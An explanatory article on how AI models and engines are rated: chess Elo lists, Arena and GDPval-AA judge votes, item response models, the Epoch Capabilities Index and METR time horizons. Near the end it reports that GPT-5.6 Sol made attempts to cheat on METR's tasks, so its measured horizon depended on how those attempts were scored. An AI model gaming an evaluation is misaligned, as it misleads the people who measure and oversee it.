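These estimates span more than 900 points. Some of the spread may come from reasoning settings and from chance, since o3 has played only 27 games on ChessBenchLLM's list. But most probably comes from differences in scales and rules. The estimated gap between o3 and Grok varied much less. It was 400 points in Carlsen's estimates and 291 in Kaggle's, which predict scores of 91% and 84% for o3 against Grok.

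Language models have improved considerably since then. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reported in February that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led Kaggle's chess ranking, well ahead of the Gemini 2.5 models. ChessBenchLLM's November 2026 list includes newer models.

| Model and reasoning setting | Lichess Classical rating | 95% range | Games | Estimated FIDE rating |
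|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 | 2132 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high) | 2178 | 1973–2384 | 18 | 2040 |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 | 1763 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 | 1652 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (high) | 1587 | 1416–1758 | 23 | none |

The order of the first two could easily be due to chance. Still, the best language models now play like strong club players, with an estimated FIDE rating about 370 points below the 2500 required for the grandmaster title. In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues found that none of the 13 models they tested could beat Maia-1100. On the November list, 20 language-model entries are rated above Maia-1100, though some are the same model at different settings.

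ChessBenchLLM allows one retry after an illegal move, and a second illegal attempt forfeits the game. The retry matters even for models that rarely make illegal moves. GPT-6 Astra's first attempt is legal 99.5% of the time, but over 40 moves it would still have an 18% chance of at least one illegal first attempt, if each move carries the same risk. Without the retry, its score against an equally strong opponent could fall from 50% to 41%, a loss of about 64 rating points, even though its legal moves would be just as good.

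The bottom of the list is less well connected to human play. Its lowest anchor is a program that picks legal moves at random, which ChessBenchLLM set at 400 because Lichess has no lower rating. The next anchor, Maia-1100, is more than 1,200 points higher. Surprisingly, GPT-5.5 at its high setting is rated 378, about level with the random program, while GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, from 2023, is rated 1643. GPT-4 is rated only 6, although OpenAI, quoted by Willison (2024), said its training data included games by players rated 1800 or higher.

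A different set of engines can also change the distances between models. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) had each model play 32 games against eight engines and anchored the results to Lichess through networks from the engine Leela Chess Zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro was rated 2201, close to its 2178 on ChessBenchLLM's list, but GPT-5.6 Sol was rated 2071, nearly 500 points above its rating there. Gemini's lead over Sol is 130 points in one test and 591 in the other, although both tests used high reasoning settings. Chance alone can't explain so large a difference, and adding a constant to one scale wouldn't remove it. The models probably respond differently to the prompts or rules of the two tests. In April, *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026) reported a third list, on which Gemini 3.1 Pro was rated 1869.

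Bhaskar and colleagues built Queen, a small language model that receives information from one of the Leela networks. Queen reached a rating of 2697, close to the 2730 of the median grandmaster in fast games on Lichess. This result shows how well a language model can use a chess engine's knowledge, not how well general-purpose models play. Two stripped-down versions of Queen and another small model, C1-4B, were all rated at exactly 514. C1-4B lost every game, which gives no finite estimate, so the figure must come from the method of calculation.

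The colour of the pieces can affect a model's rating more than a person's. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* describes a model trained on games in which a strong engine always played White. The model's rating is 2000 counting only its games as White, but it lost every game as Black, and its rating over all games is 1301.

None of these lists includes many games against people. According to ChessBenchLLM, language models would probably do worse against humans, who are better at finding and exploiting repeated weaknesses. KataGo's losses to amateurs suggest this is a serious possibility.

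### Draws and opening positions

At the top of the scale, large differences in chess knowledge can produce small differences in rating because so many games are drawn. If one engine never loses to another and beats it once in ten games, it scores 55% and leads by 35 points. If it wins once in a hundred games, its lead is only 3 or 4 points. An engine could evaluate many positions more accurately than its rival and gain almost no rating points, because the rival evaluates them well enough to draw.

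Testers can influence this by choosing the starting positions. The CCRL group, whose lists include those for Fischer Random chess, bars engines from using their own libraries of opening moves. Ismail reports that its engines start from a shared library at most 12 moves deep and have 15 minutes for 40 moves. The choice of library affects both fairness and the size of the rating gaps.

Suppose the stronger engine wins 10% of games from balanced openings and draws the rest, which gives it a lead of 35 Elo points. The testers then switch to openings that favour White, with each engine playing White half the time. The stronger engine now wins 70% of its games with White, the weaker one wins 30% of its own games with White, and all other games are drawn. The stronger engine therefore scores 85% with White and 35% with Black, an average of 60%, and its lead doubles to 70 points although neither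 program has changed. If the openings were so one-sided that White always won, both engines would score 50% and the lead would vanish.

### How far away is perfect play?

Chess skill also has an upper limit. In every position, at least one move leads to the best result still available, and a player who always found such a move could not improve. In January 2018, Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, estimated how close engines were to this limit. His post for Princeton CITP, *Singularity Skepticism 3*, is mainly about whether progress in chess is linear or exponential, but the limit exists on either scale.

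Felten imagined a player, Alice, who makes an error in 1% of positions. At 50 moves per game, she makes one error every two games on average. Felten simplified this to mean that half of her games contain no error. In those games she matches a perfect opponent and takes half the points. Even if she loses all the others, she scores 25%. That score corresponds to a deficit of 191 rating points, so perfect play can be at most about 200 points above her.

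His simplification was slightly pessimistic. If errors occur independently, some games contain two or more, so about 60% contain none. Alice then scores at least 30%, so perfect play is at most about 145 points above her.

Alice's error rate is hard to measure. An engine that checks her moves will miss any error it would have made itself. Her usual opponents may also give her easier problems than a perfect player would. When several moves are equally good in theory, a perfect player could choose the one most likely to lead her into an error. Against such a player, her error rate might rise well above 1%, and the 200-point limit would no longer hold.

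An International Master in correspondence chess who read Felten's post proposed a test that avoids the first of these problems. Computers have solved every position with seven or fewer pieces, so one could make engines play such positions without access to the solutions and count their true errors. This would give exact error rates, but only for endgames.

Felten cited work by Regan that put perfect play at around 3600. Felten put Stockfish at about 3400 and thought DeepMind's new AlphaZero might be near 3500, which would mean scoring about 36% against a perfect player. Engine ratings had been rising by about 50 points a year, and Felten concluded that this growth could continue for only a couple of years and would probably flatten out soon after. Another reader objected that AlphaZero's match against Stockfish had been unfair, partly because Stockfish had to play without its opening library.

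At the old rate, Stockfish would have risen from 3400 to 3800 in eight years. *Deep Research Report* gives Stockfish 17.1 a rating of 3653 on CCRL's main list in March 2026, and the other testing group's list had Stockfish 18 at 3612 in February. If Felten's starting figure came from a comparable scale, Stockfish gained about 210 to 250 points, or roughly half the old rate. He was right to expect a slowdown, but growth continued for longer than he predicted.

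Both ratings are now above Regan's estimate for perfect play. Stockfish cannot play better than perfectly, so the estimate may have been too low, or the engine lists may have a different zero from Regan's scale. The shared opening positions may also have stretched the gaps between engines.

A direct match would avoid the question of zeros. If the Stockfish of early 2018 was within 200 points of perfect play, no later program should score more than about 76% against it over a long match from the normal starting position. Based on the rise on the engine lists, today's Stockfish should score 77% to 81%, slightly above this limit. A score clearly above the limit would show that the 2018 version was further from perfect play than Felten thought. A lower score would be harder to interpret, because two imperfect engines can also draw most of their games when neither can exploit the other's errors.

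## Rating work by judges' votes

The rules of chess decide who wins a game, but rating people or models on work such as contract summaries or web pages requires a judge. Usually, two models are given the same request, and a judge sees both answers without the models' names and picks the winner. A Bradley–Terry fit then turns thousands of these results into ratings, as it would for games.

When judges vote on models' work, a different judge would often change the result, which a different arbiter would rarely do in chess. The ratings therefore reflect the judges and their requests as well as the models.

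### Arena

The best-known list of this kind grew out of research at the University of California, Berkeley, and began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became LMArena and has been called Arena since January 2026 (TechCentral, 2026). Anyone can type a request on the site, read two anonymous answers and vote. On 22 November, its text leaderboard covered 427 models and was based on 9.2 million votes (Arena, 2026).

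Arena has separate boards for other kinds of work, including one for front-end development, which means building the part of a website that visitors see and use. Voters there compare two applications instead of two texts. According to Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)*, the site shows them even applications that contain errors.

In the week ending 22 November, Claude Fable 5.2 had a rating of 1503 on the text board and 1824 on the front-end board. Both figures come from IT之家 (2026), a Chinese technology site that summarises the boards every week. Arena's own text page lists the model one point lower. Other models have a similar gap between the two boards, so the 321-point difference does not mean that Fable 5.2 is that much better at web pages than at conversation.

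| Model | Text | Front-end | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1503 | 1824 | 321 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 | 1769 | 242 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1482 | 1683 | 201 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 1484 | 1670 | 186 |
| Kimi K3 | 1488 | 1659 | 171 |

No voter compared a web page with a conversation, so the votes can't show that all five models are better at web pages than at conversation, as the same reasoning would imply. Each board has its own zero, as separate chess lists do. Adding the same number of points to every rating on one board wouldn't align the two, because the differences between the models' ratings on the two boards range from 171 to 321 points.

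The rating gap between two models on the same board predicts how they will score against each other. Fable 5.2 is 24 points behind Gemini 4 Carbon on text and 55 points ahead on front-end work, so its predicted scores are 47% and 58%. Both gaps are larger than their margins of error, about 13 and 22 points. Fable 5.2 therefore does better against Gemini 4 Carbon at web pages than in conversation. Some of the difference may come from Fable 5.2's reasoning setting, which was Max on the text board and xHigh on the front-end board.

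Front-end ratings are also high because the top of that board has risen quickly. LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard* (2026) had a top score of 1511 on 9 January. By 19 June the leader on Arena's front-end board, Claude Fable 5, had 1654, and in mid-October the top score was 1813, according to IT之家. The scores rose because newer models were winning more votes against the same opponents, not because the whole list drifted upward. One older model, GLM 5.2, moved only from 1593 in June to 1603 in October. On the text board, the top score rose by just 18 points between early July and late November.

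### From first place to tenth

The gap between first and tenth place also differs greatly between the boards. In the table, "coding questions" means the text board's votes on programming.

| Board | Week ending | First | Tenth | Gap | Predicted score, first against tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 18 October | 1525 | 1494 | 31 | 54% |
| Text | 22 November | 1527 | 1501 | 26 | 54% |
| Coding questions | 18 October | 1562 | 1540 | 22 | 53% |
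| Front-end | 18 October | 1813 | 1674 | 139 | 69% |
| Front-end | 22 November | 1824 | 1743 | 81 | 61% |

Voters on the text board would be almost as likely to prefer the tenth-ranked model's answer as the top-ranked model's. The leader has a clear but moderate advantage on the front-end board.

The gap between first and tenth place on the front-end leaderboard shrank by 58 points in five weeks, even though the leader's rating rose, because strong new models entered. One version of Qwen 3.8 Max had 1674 points in both October and November but fell from tenth to twentieth. The gap therefore depends on how many companies have recently released good models, which makes it a poor measure of how much skill varies in a field.

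### Ties, length and position

Arena also publishes a text board that leaves out ties. Around mid-November, first place led tenth by 29 points on the default board and by 36 on the board without ties. Most models have about a quarter fewer votes there, so about a quarter of all votes are probably ties.

Dropping ties is enough to explain the wider gap. A lead of 29 points means an expected score of 54.2%. If 25% of votes are ties, that score comes from 41.7% wins and 33.3% losses. Without the ties, the leader wins 55.6% of the votes, which corresponds to a lead of 39 points. Dropping ties stretches the scale by about a third, even though the voters and the answers are the same.

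Voters also respond to how an answer looks. Long answers with headings and lists can win votes that their content would not. Arena's default text board corrects for this by adding a term to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds that A beats B = (R_A − R_B) / 174 + β × x

Here x is the difference in style between the two answers, such as in length, and β is the weight voters give it. The calculation estimates β and the ratings together from the votes. If voters tend to prefer longer answers whichever models wrote them, β accounts for that preference, and a model no longer gains rating points just for writing longer answers.

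The correction can change the order near the top. On the corrected list, Meta's Muse Wonder was third with 1511 points and Claude Opus 5.5 was fourth with 1507. On Arena's uncorrected list, Opus 5.5 was second with 1516 and Muse Wonder was seventh with 1501. The lists date from different weeks, so some of the difference may come from new votes.

Neither order is clearly better. The corrected ratings estimate what voters would choose if both answers had the same style. But an answer may be longer because it contains more useful detail, and then the correction removes credit for that detail. The correction also doesn't address false answers of ordinary length. In August 2025, Arena found that style had different effects on its search board than in ordinary chat, and it returned that board to the plain Bradley–Terry model while it studied those effects.

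Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes two more biases. In March 2026 the site began turning 10% of ordinary conversations with a single model into contests between two randomly chosen ones. Voters in these contests favoured the answer on the left. They also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. When Arena started counting these votes in May, it added a term for each bias to the rating model, as it had for style.

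### Moving a model up the board

Someone who knows which model wrote an answer can vote for a favourite model. The simplest way to find out is to ask the models their names, so Arena discards conversations in which users try this. These account for less than 4% of votes. Arena also limits the number of votes it keeps for the most frequently repeated requests, which removes about another 10%. Since September 2025 it has also removed users whose voting patterns are statistically anomalous.

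These filters matter because ratings near the top of the text board are close together. In November, the models in seventh to tenth place were within 2 points of each other. Fable 5.2, in seventh, had 5,216 votes, and turning about 15 of its wins into losses would have lowered its rating by 2 points, level with tenth place.

Chance alone can easily have the same effect, since the margin of error on Fable 5.2's rating was ±9 points. Confirming a 2-point lead would take nearly 120,000 head-to-head votes, assuming no ties. Arena shows a range of possible ranks beside each model, and in mid-November the ninth-place model could have ranked anywhere from fourth to twentieth.

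Companies can also rise in the rankings even when every vote is honest. Arena lets them test unreleased models under hidden names, so a company can try many versions and release the one with the highest score. In 2025 critics counted 27 versions that Meta had tested privately before it released Llama 4. Arena replied that every company was free to submit more models for testing.

If all 27 versions are equally good and each score has a margin of error of 10 points either way, the highest score will be about 10 points too high on average, purely by luck. On the November text board, 10 points separated third place from seventh.

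Fresh votes after the release remove this kind of luck. Since September 2025, Arena has labeled scores "preliminary" for models it first tested anonymously, until enough new votes arrive. But repeated testing also teaches a company what Arena's voters like, and new votes don't remove that advantage. If the versions differ in tone or layout, the winner may be the one voters actually prefer, in which case its high rating will last. However, a version selected for pleasing these voters may not be more useful to anyone else.

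It is hard to tell how much companies have gained in this way. By April 2025, companies with proprietary models tended to have higher scores, more models on the board and more votes, but they may also have had better models. In July 2025 Arena began to give less weight to each vote on pairings that appear often, so that heavily tested models would not dominate the fit. This widened the margins of error and produced more ties in the ranking.

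### Office work with human and AI judges

In 2025 OpenAI published GDPval, a collection of 1,320 work tasks from 44 occupations. Each task requires a finished product, such as a spreadsheet, a presentation or a plan of where a touring band's equipment goes on stage. In OpenAI's own test, professionals in the field judge the work. According to Epoch AI, each judge sees the task and two unlabelled pieces of work, one by a model and one by a human expert, and ranks them.

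Judges rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the strongest model in the original test, as good as or better than the human expert's on 47–48% of tasks, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. That figure counts every tie as a success. If a model wins 38% of comparisons, ties 10% and loses 52%, it is as good or better in 48%, but its expected score is 43%, counting each tie as half a win. A score of 48% would put the model 14 rating points behind the human experts, while 43% would put it 49 points behind.

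Human experts are slow and expensive, so the testing company Artificial Analysis uses AI judges for its own version, GDPval-AA. Models work on 220 of the tasks with access to the web and a computer, and judges compare the work of two models at a time. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* names the judges as GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. One of the three, usually drawn at random, decides each comparison without knowing which models did the work. Gemini judges every task involving audio or video. The company uses judges from three developers to limit the effect of a judge favouring its own family of models.

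AI judges also make errors. Doroshenko lists a test of 27 models in which even the best had an "order flip" rate of 19.8%, presumably the share of verdicts that changed when the two answers swapped places. Artificial Analysis randomises the order, so neither model benefits on average, but the verdicts that depend on order then become random and pull every score towards 50%. If a judge would otherwise prefer A's work in 90% of comparisons but decides a fifth of them by order alone, A scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%, and its rating lead falls from 382 points to 263.

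Artificial Analysis now corrects for unreliable verdicts with a version of the Bradley–Terry model called Crowd-BT. In its standard form, a judge gives the verdict that the ratings call for with probability q and the opposite one otherwise. If A should win with probability p, the judge therefore picks A with probability

q × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p)

With p at 90% and q at 0.9, this is again 82%. A plain fit to that result would give A a lead of 263 points, but Crowd-BT recovers the lead of 382. The company estimates q from past judgements. When it adopted the model, the ratings shifted but their order stayed largely the same. The correction assumes that errors are equally likely in either direction, so it won't correct for a taste the judges share, such as a preference for a certain style.

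### Changing the anchor

GDPval-AA has had several scales. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis set the work of human experts at about 1000 points. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1638 on this scale and 1890 on the older one, a drop of 252 points due only to the change of scale. Its lead over GPT-5.5 was similar on both, at 107 and 121 points.

On the June scale, Opus 4.8 leads human experts by 638 points, which predicts a score of 97.5% against them when AI models are the judges. Human professionals might choose differently. OpenAI tested an automated grader that agreed with human experts on 66% of comparisons, while the experts agreed with each other on 71%. By that measure the grader was nearly as good as a second expert, but agreement doesn't prove that either was right. Polished formatting may sway both human and AI judges, and it accounted for part of Opus 4.1's lead in the original test.

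The current version fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at its max setting, at 1600 points. It has no human anchor, so a score of 1000 no longer represents the level of a human expert. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866 points and Fable 5.2 sixth with 1830. The margin of error is about 26 points either way, so the order of the top six models is uncertain.

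Some differences between GDPval-AA and Arena are too large to be chance. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 1856 points on GDPval-AA and leads Gemini 4 Carbon by 123, which predicts a score of 67% against it. On Arena's text board, Kimi trails Gemini by 45 points, which predicts 44%. Kimi may be better at office work and worse at conversation, or AI judges may value its work more than the public does. It's impossible to tell which from these two lists, because they differ in both tasks and judges. Having human experts judge a sample of the same office work would help separate the two explanations.

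### Preferred and correct

Correctness is only one of many qualities that shape a judge's preference. TechCentral notes that people voting on Arena reward answers they like, whether or not the answers are right. Correctness counts for more when judges can check it. Anyone can see that a button on a web page doesn't work, but few people who ask a medical question could spot a wrong dose in the answer.

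Expert judges can do better. The legal software company Harvey found that when experts chose between two otherwise thorough pieces of legal work, invented facts and sources were a main reason for rejecting one. Artificial Analysis therefore gives no credit in its version of Harvey's test to a document containing a serious fabrication, however good the rest is.

AA-Briefcase, a newer test of office work from Artificial Analysis, separately scores qualities that a single vote would combine. According to its developer, AI judges check whether each piece of work meets specific requirements, such as using the right evidence and reaching the right conclusion. They also compare pairs of submissions, once on the quality of the analysis and once on presentation. The headline rating combines all three results, but the separate results can show whether a model leads because of its conclusions or its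 presentation.

### When judges cannot tell the answers apart

A rating gap can be small because two models are equally good or because the judges can't see the difference. Suppose model A answers 95% of questions correctly and model B 70%. Only one of them is right on 32% of questions, and it is usually A. If judges always notice when only one answer is right, and otherwise choose at random, A wins 62.5% of the votes and leads by 89 rating points. If they notice only one time in five, A wins 52.5% and leads by 17 points. Although B makes six times as many errors, that lead is smaller than the gap between first and tenth place on Arena's text board.

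The order can even reverse. If voters still notice the difference one time in five, but otherwise prefer B's friendlier style 55% of the time, A's score falls to 48% and B leads by 15 points. More votes would make this result more certain, but it would still be just as misleading about which model is right more often.

Something like this may be happening at the top of the text board. Claude Opus 4.6 joined it in February 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November, and both have 1503 points. But Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), which is based on longer sessions of programming work by models, has Fable 5.2 in first place, 107 points ahead of second. Although its points may not be equivalent to Elo points, Fable 5.2 clearly stands out there in a way it doesn't in chat.

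In October, GPT-6 Astra had 1542 points on coding questions and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro had 1539, so voters had almost no preference between them. On the front-end board, where voters could try out the finished applications, Astra led by 157 points, which predicts a score of 71%. This may be because people find it easier to judge a working web page than code in a chat window, or because Astra is better only at building web pages and the two are equally good at answering coding questions. Running the code from the chat answers would show which is true.

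The requests also affect how close the ratings are. If people ask for a birthday message or the capital of Peru, all the leading models may answer so well that voters choose by taste. In November 2025 Arena introduced a board that uses only the most demanding 5.5% of requests, selected for their specificity and the depth of reasoning they need. It found that these requests separated the same models more sharply, so part of the closeness on the main board must come from what people ask.

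## Rating by test questions

Some answers can be checked without a vote, for example by checking a sum or running a program. Each test question can then count as an opponent, which a model beats by solving it and loses to by failing. A model that takes a thousand-question exam plays a thousand games, all against questions rather than other models. The questions that two models both attempted link their ratings, just as common opponents link the ratings of two chess players.

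### The Elo formula for exams

Psychologists have long rated people this way. An item response model gives each test taker an ability and each question a difficulty on the same scale, and predicts success from the difference. In Elo units, the simplest version is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − R)/400))

where P is the chance of success, R the ability and D the difficulty. If D were an opponent's rating, this would be Elo's formula exactly. A question rated 1700 is one that a model rated 1700 solves half the time. This version carries the name of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch.

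Questions also differ in how sharply they separate strong test takers from weak ones. A second parameter, the slope s, allows for this:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(s(D − R)/400))

Two questions can both have a difficulty of 1500 but differ in slope, such as a steep one with a slope of 2 and a flat one with a slope of 0.5. A model rated 1300 solves the steep question 9% of the time and the flat one 36%. A model rated 1700 solves the steep one 91% of the time and the flat one 64%. The steep question is therefore harder for the weaker model and easier for the stronger one, so no single order of difficulty holds for both models. The models can still be ranked, because a higher rating improves the chances on both questions.

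Solving a question with a steeper slope raises a model's rating more. If all slopes are equal, two models that solve the same number of questions on the same test get the same rating, whichever questions they solved.

Multiple-choice tests need a further correction for guessing. With four options, a model that picks at random is right 25% of the time even on the hardest question, but the formulas above predict almost zero. The usual fix adds a third parameter, c, for the guessing rate, which changes the prediction to c + (1 − c) × P.

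### Three models and four questions

Suppose model A attempts two easy questions, model C attempts two hard ones, and model B attempts all four. Each model tries each of its questions 20 times, since its answer may vary between attempts.

| Model | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 | not tried | not tried | 37.5% |
| B | 15 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 40% |
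| C | not tried | not tried | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 37.5% |

The averages make the three models look about equally good. To find their ratings, we can fix B's rating at 1500. B solves question 2 half the time, so that question is also rated 1500. B's odds of solving question 1 are 3 to 1, so question 1 is rated 191 points lower than B, at 1309. The same calculation puts question 3 at 1691 and question 4 at 1882. A solves question 1 half the time, so A is rated 1309. C solves question 3 half the time, so C is rated 1691. C is therefore rated 382 points higher than A, even though they have the same average.

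These ratings also predict results on questions a solver has not yet tried. C should solve question 1 in 90% of attempts, and A should solve question 4 in about one attempt out of 28. Running those attempts would test the rating model.

I chose numbers that fit perfectly, which real results never do.

With only 20 attempts per pair, the standard error of the gap between A and C is about 127 points, so the 95% margin is about 250 points either way. The comparison also depends on B. If B had seen the answers to questions 1 and 2 in training, those questions would look too easy, and A's rating would be too low.

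### AGI-Elo and the hardest case

*AGI-Elo* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to six datasets in vision, language and action. Every model and every test case started at 1500 points with a large uncertainty. Each attempt by a model at a test case counted as a game and changed both ratings by the rules of Glicko, with the games taken in random order. The difficulty of a photograph or a programming problem therefore depended entirely on which models succeeded on it. Where a task allowed partial success, such as finding some of the objects in a picture, the score could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

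| Task and dataset | Test cases | Hardest case | Best AI model | Its expected score on the hardest case | Shortfall from 50% mastery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the object in a picture (ImageNet) | 50,000 | 2390 | 2035 | 12% | 355 |
| Locating objects (COCO) | 4,952 | 2133 | 1746 | 10% | 387 |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 13,957 | 2446 | 2159 | 16% | 287 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 880 | 2263 | 1940 | 13% | 324 |
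| Predicting traffic (Waymo) | 44,097 | 2014 | 1690 | 13% | 325 |
| Planning a drive (NAVSIM) | 12,147 | 2273 | 2041 | 21% | 233 |

"Mastery" here means reaching a chosen expected score on the hardest case in the dataset. For 50% mastery, a model's rating must equal that case's rating. For 90% it must be 382 points higher, and for 99%, 798 points higher. The best image model is therefore 355 points short of 50% mastery, 736 short of 90% and 1,153 short of 99%. The two larger gaps provide no extra evidence, because the formula adds the same 382 or 798 points on every dataset.

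A definition of mastery based on one case is fragile. If every model fails a case, the results set no upper limit on its difficulty, and its rating depends on the starting values and on how many models tried it. A mislabeled picture would look like one of the hardest in the dataset, although better vision would not help a model match the wrong label.

The shortfalls also can't be used to rank the six tasks. Planning a drive has the smallest shortfall, but its hardest case may be easier than the hardest picture, and the two datasets score success differently. Comparisons within one dataset are safer. On ImageNet, the best model of 2022 was rated 449 points above the 2012 model AlexNet. AlexNet had at least even odds of success on 64% of the pictures, and the 2022 model had them on about 85%. On NAVSIM, a human expert's driving was rated about 212 points above the best AI model and 21 points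 short of 50% mastery.

Sun and colleagues checked the predictions by grouping cases of similar difficulty. The average error ranged from 1.7 percentage points for locating objects to 6.6 for the multiple-choice questions, perhaps because their rating model does not account for guessing. They also found that the ratings ranked models in almost the same order as average scores did. This is weaker support because every model attempted nearly every case, so the two rankings could hardly have differed.

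### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Standard tests for AI models, known as benchmarks, tend to become too easy within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. A model from 2023 and one from 2026 may therefore have no useful test in common. To compare such models, the Epoch Capabilities Index, launched in 2025, treats each benchmark as a single opponent with its own difficulty and slope. Epoch AI now combines 41 benchmarks, linked by models tested on several of them, as B linked the easy and hard questions above.

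Researchers can place two benchmarks on one scale by comparing the scores of many models that took both. GPT-5 mini, for example, scored 78% on a set of mock olympiad-qualifying problems and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder mathematics benchmark. A model that has taken only tests as hard as FrontierMath can then be ranked alongside one that has taken only easier tests. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results before it gives a model an index value.

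Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on its index. The first anchor sets the zero, as on an Elo list, and the second sets the size of a point. An index point therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed change in the odds of a correct answer. On FrontierMath, GPT-5 nano had an index of 138.8 and a score of 8%, while GPT-5 mini had 142.0 and 19%. That difference of about 3 index points corresponds to about 172 Elo points, but the Elo figure would differ on a benchmark with a different slope.

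| Model | Released | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | anchor |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | anchor |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |

The last three intervals overlap so much that the order of those models is uncertain, but the trend is clearer. In data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the record had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, up from 6 points a year before that. If this trend continues, a record-setting model released in early December 2026 should score about 169, with a 90% interval from 165 to 175.

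Estimates that include companies' unreleased models or data show faster progress. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic's models, including internal ones, and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

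Epoch also calculates separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with 160 overall. Relative to other models, it is better at mathematics than at other things. But Epoch scales every domain's index to the general one, so the indices can't show whether AI models as a group are better at mathematics than at programming.

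Weaknesses in the benchmarks also affect the index. Developers can train models specifically to do well on the benchmarks, and Epoch sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively. A specialised model may get a low value despite being excellent in its field. New results can change the values of older models, because Epoch refits all the results together.

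### Measuring difficulty in human time

METR instead measures a task's difficulty by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's "50% time horizon", the task length, in human time, at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes two-hour tasks several times faster than a person.

As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's successes against the logarithm of human time. This is the same as

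odds of success = (H / T)^b

where H is the model's horizon, T is the human time and b is the slope. If b is 1, a model with a two-hour horizon has odds of 2 to 1 on a one-hour task and 1 to 2 on a four-hour task. Horizons and task lengths therefore act as strengths on the win-odds scale, measured in hours. Their logarithms behave like Elo ratings, and each doubling of the horizon is worth 120 × b points.

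METR fits a separate slope for each model, so the ranking of models can depend on the success rate chosen. Suppose one model has a four-hour horizon at a 50% success rate and a slope of 0.5, and another has a two-hour horizon at the same rate and a slope of 1. At an 80% success rate, the first model's horizon is 15 minutes and the second's is 30, so the second ranks higher.

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. For most of them, METR pays professionals, who average about five years of experience, to attempt the work, and takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares these people to new hires, who lack the background knowledge of someone already working on a project and would often be slower.

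Few of the longest tasks have measured human completion times. In January, METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks, 31 of which take at least eight hours. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and relied mostly on estimates for the others.

METR's horizon estimates became less reliable as models improved. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reached about 12 hours, but Understanding AI notes that the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection. METR later warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

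On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an updated measurement for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, using a new collection that includes much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) cites The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* and estimates that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra have a horizon of about a human work week, doubling every 3.6 months.

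METR's January version gave a doubling time of 131 days for the horizon since 2023. The Epoch index gives almost the same pace. At its launch, 5 index points roughly matched one doubling of the horizon, so 14 points a year would mean a doubling every 130 days. The agreement is reassuring but not independent confirmation, since the conversion came from comparing the two measures.

### How far a horizon can move

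For some models, the scoring rules matter more than the number of tasks. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the result depended heavily on how it scored the model's attempts to cheat. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) gives a horizon of 11.3 hours if these attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. The second figure is about 24 times the first, a difference of 4.6 doublings, or roughly a year and a half of progress at the recent pace.

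Errors in the human times also affect horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant.

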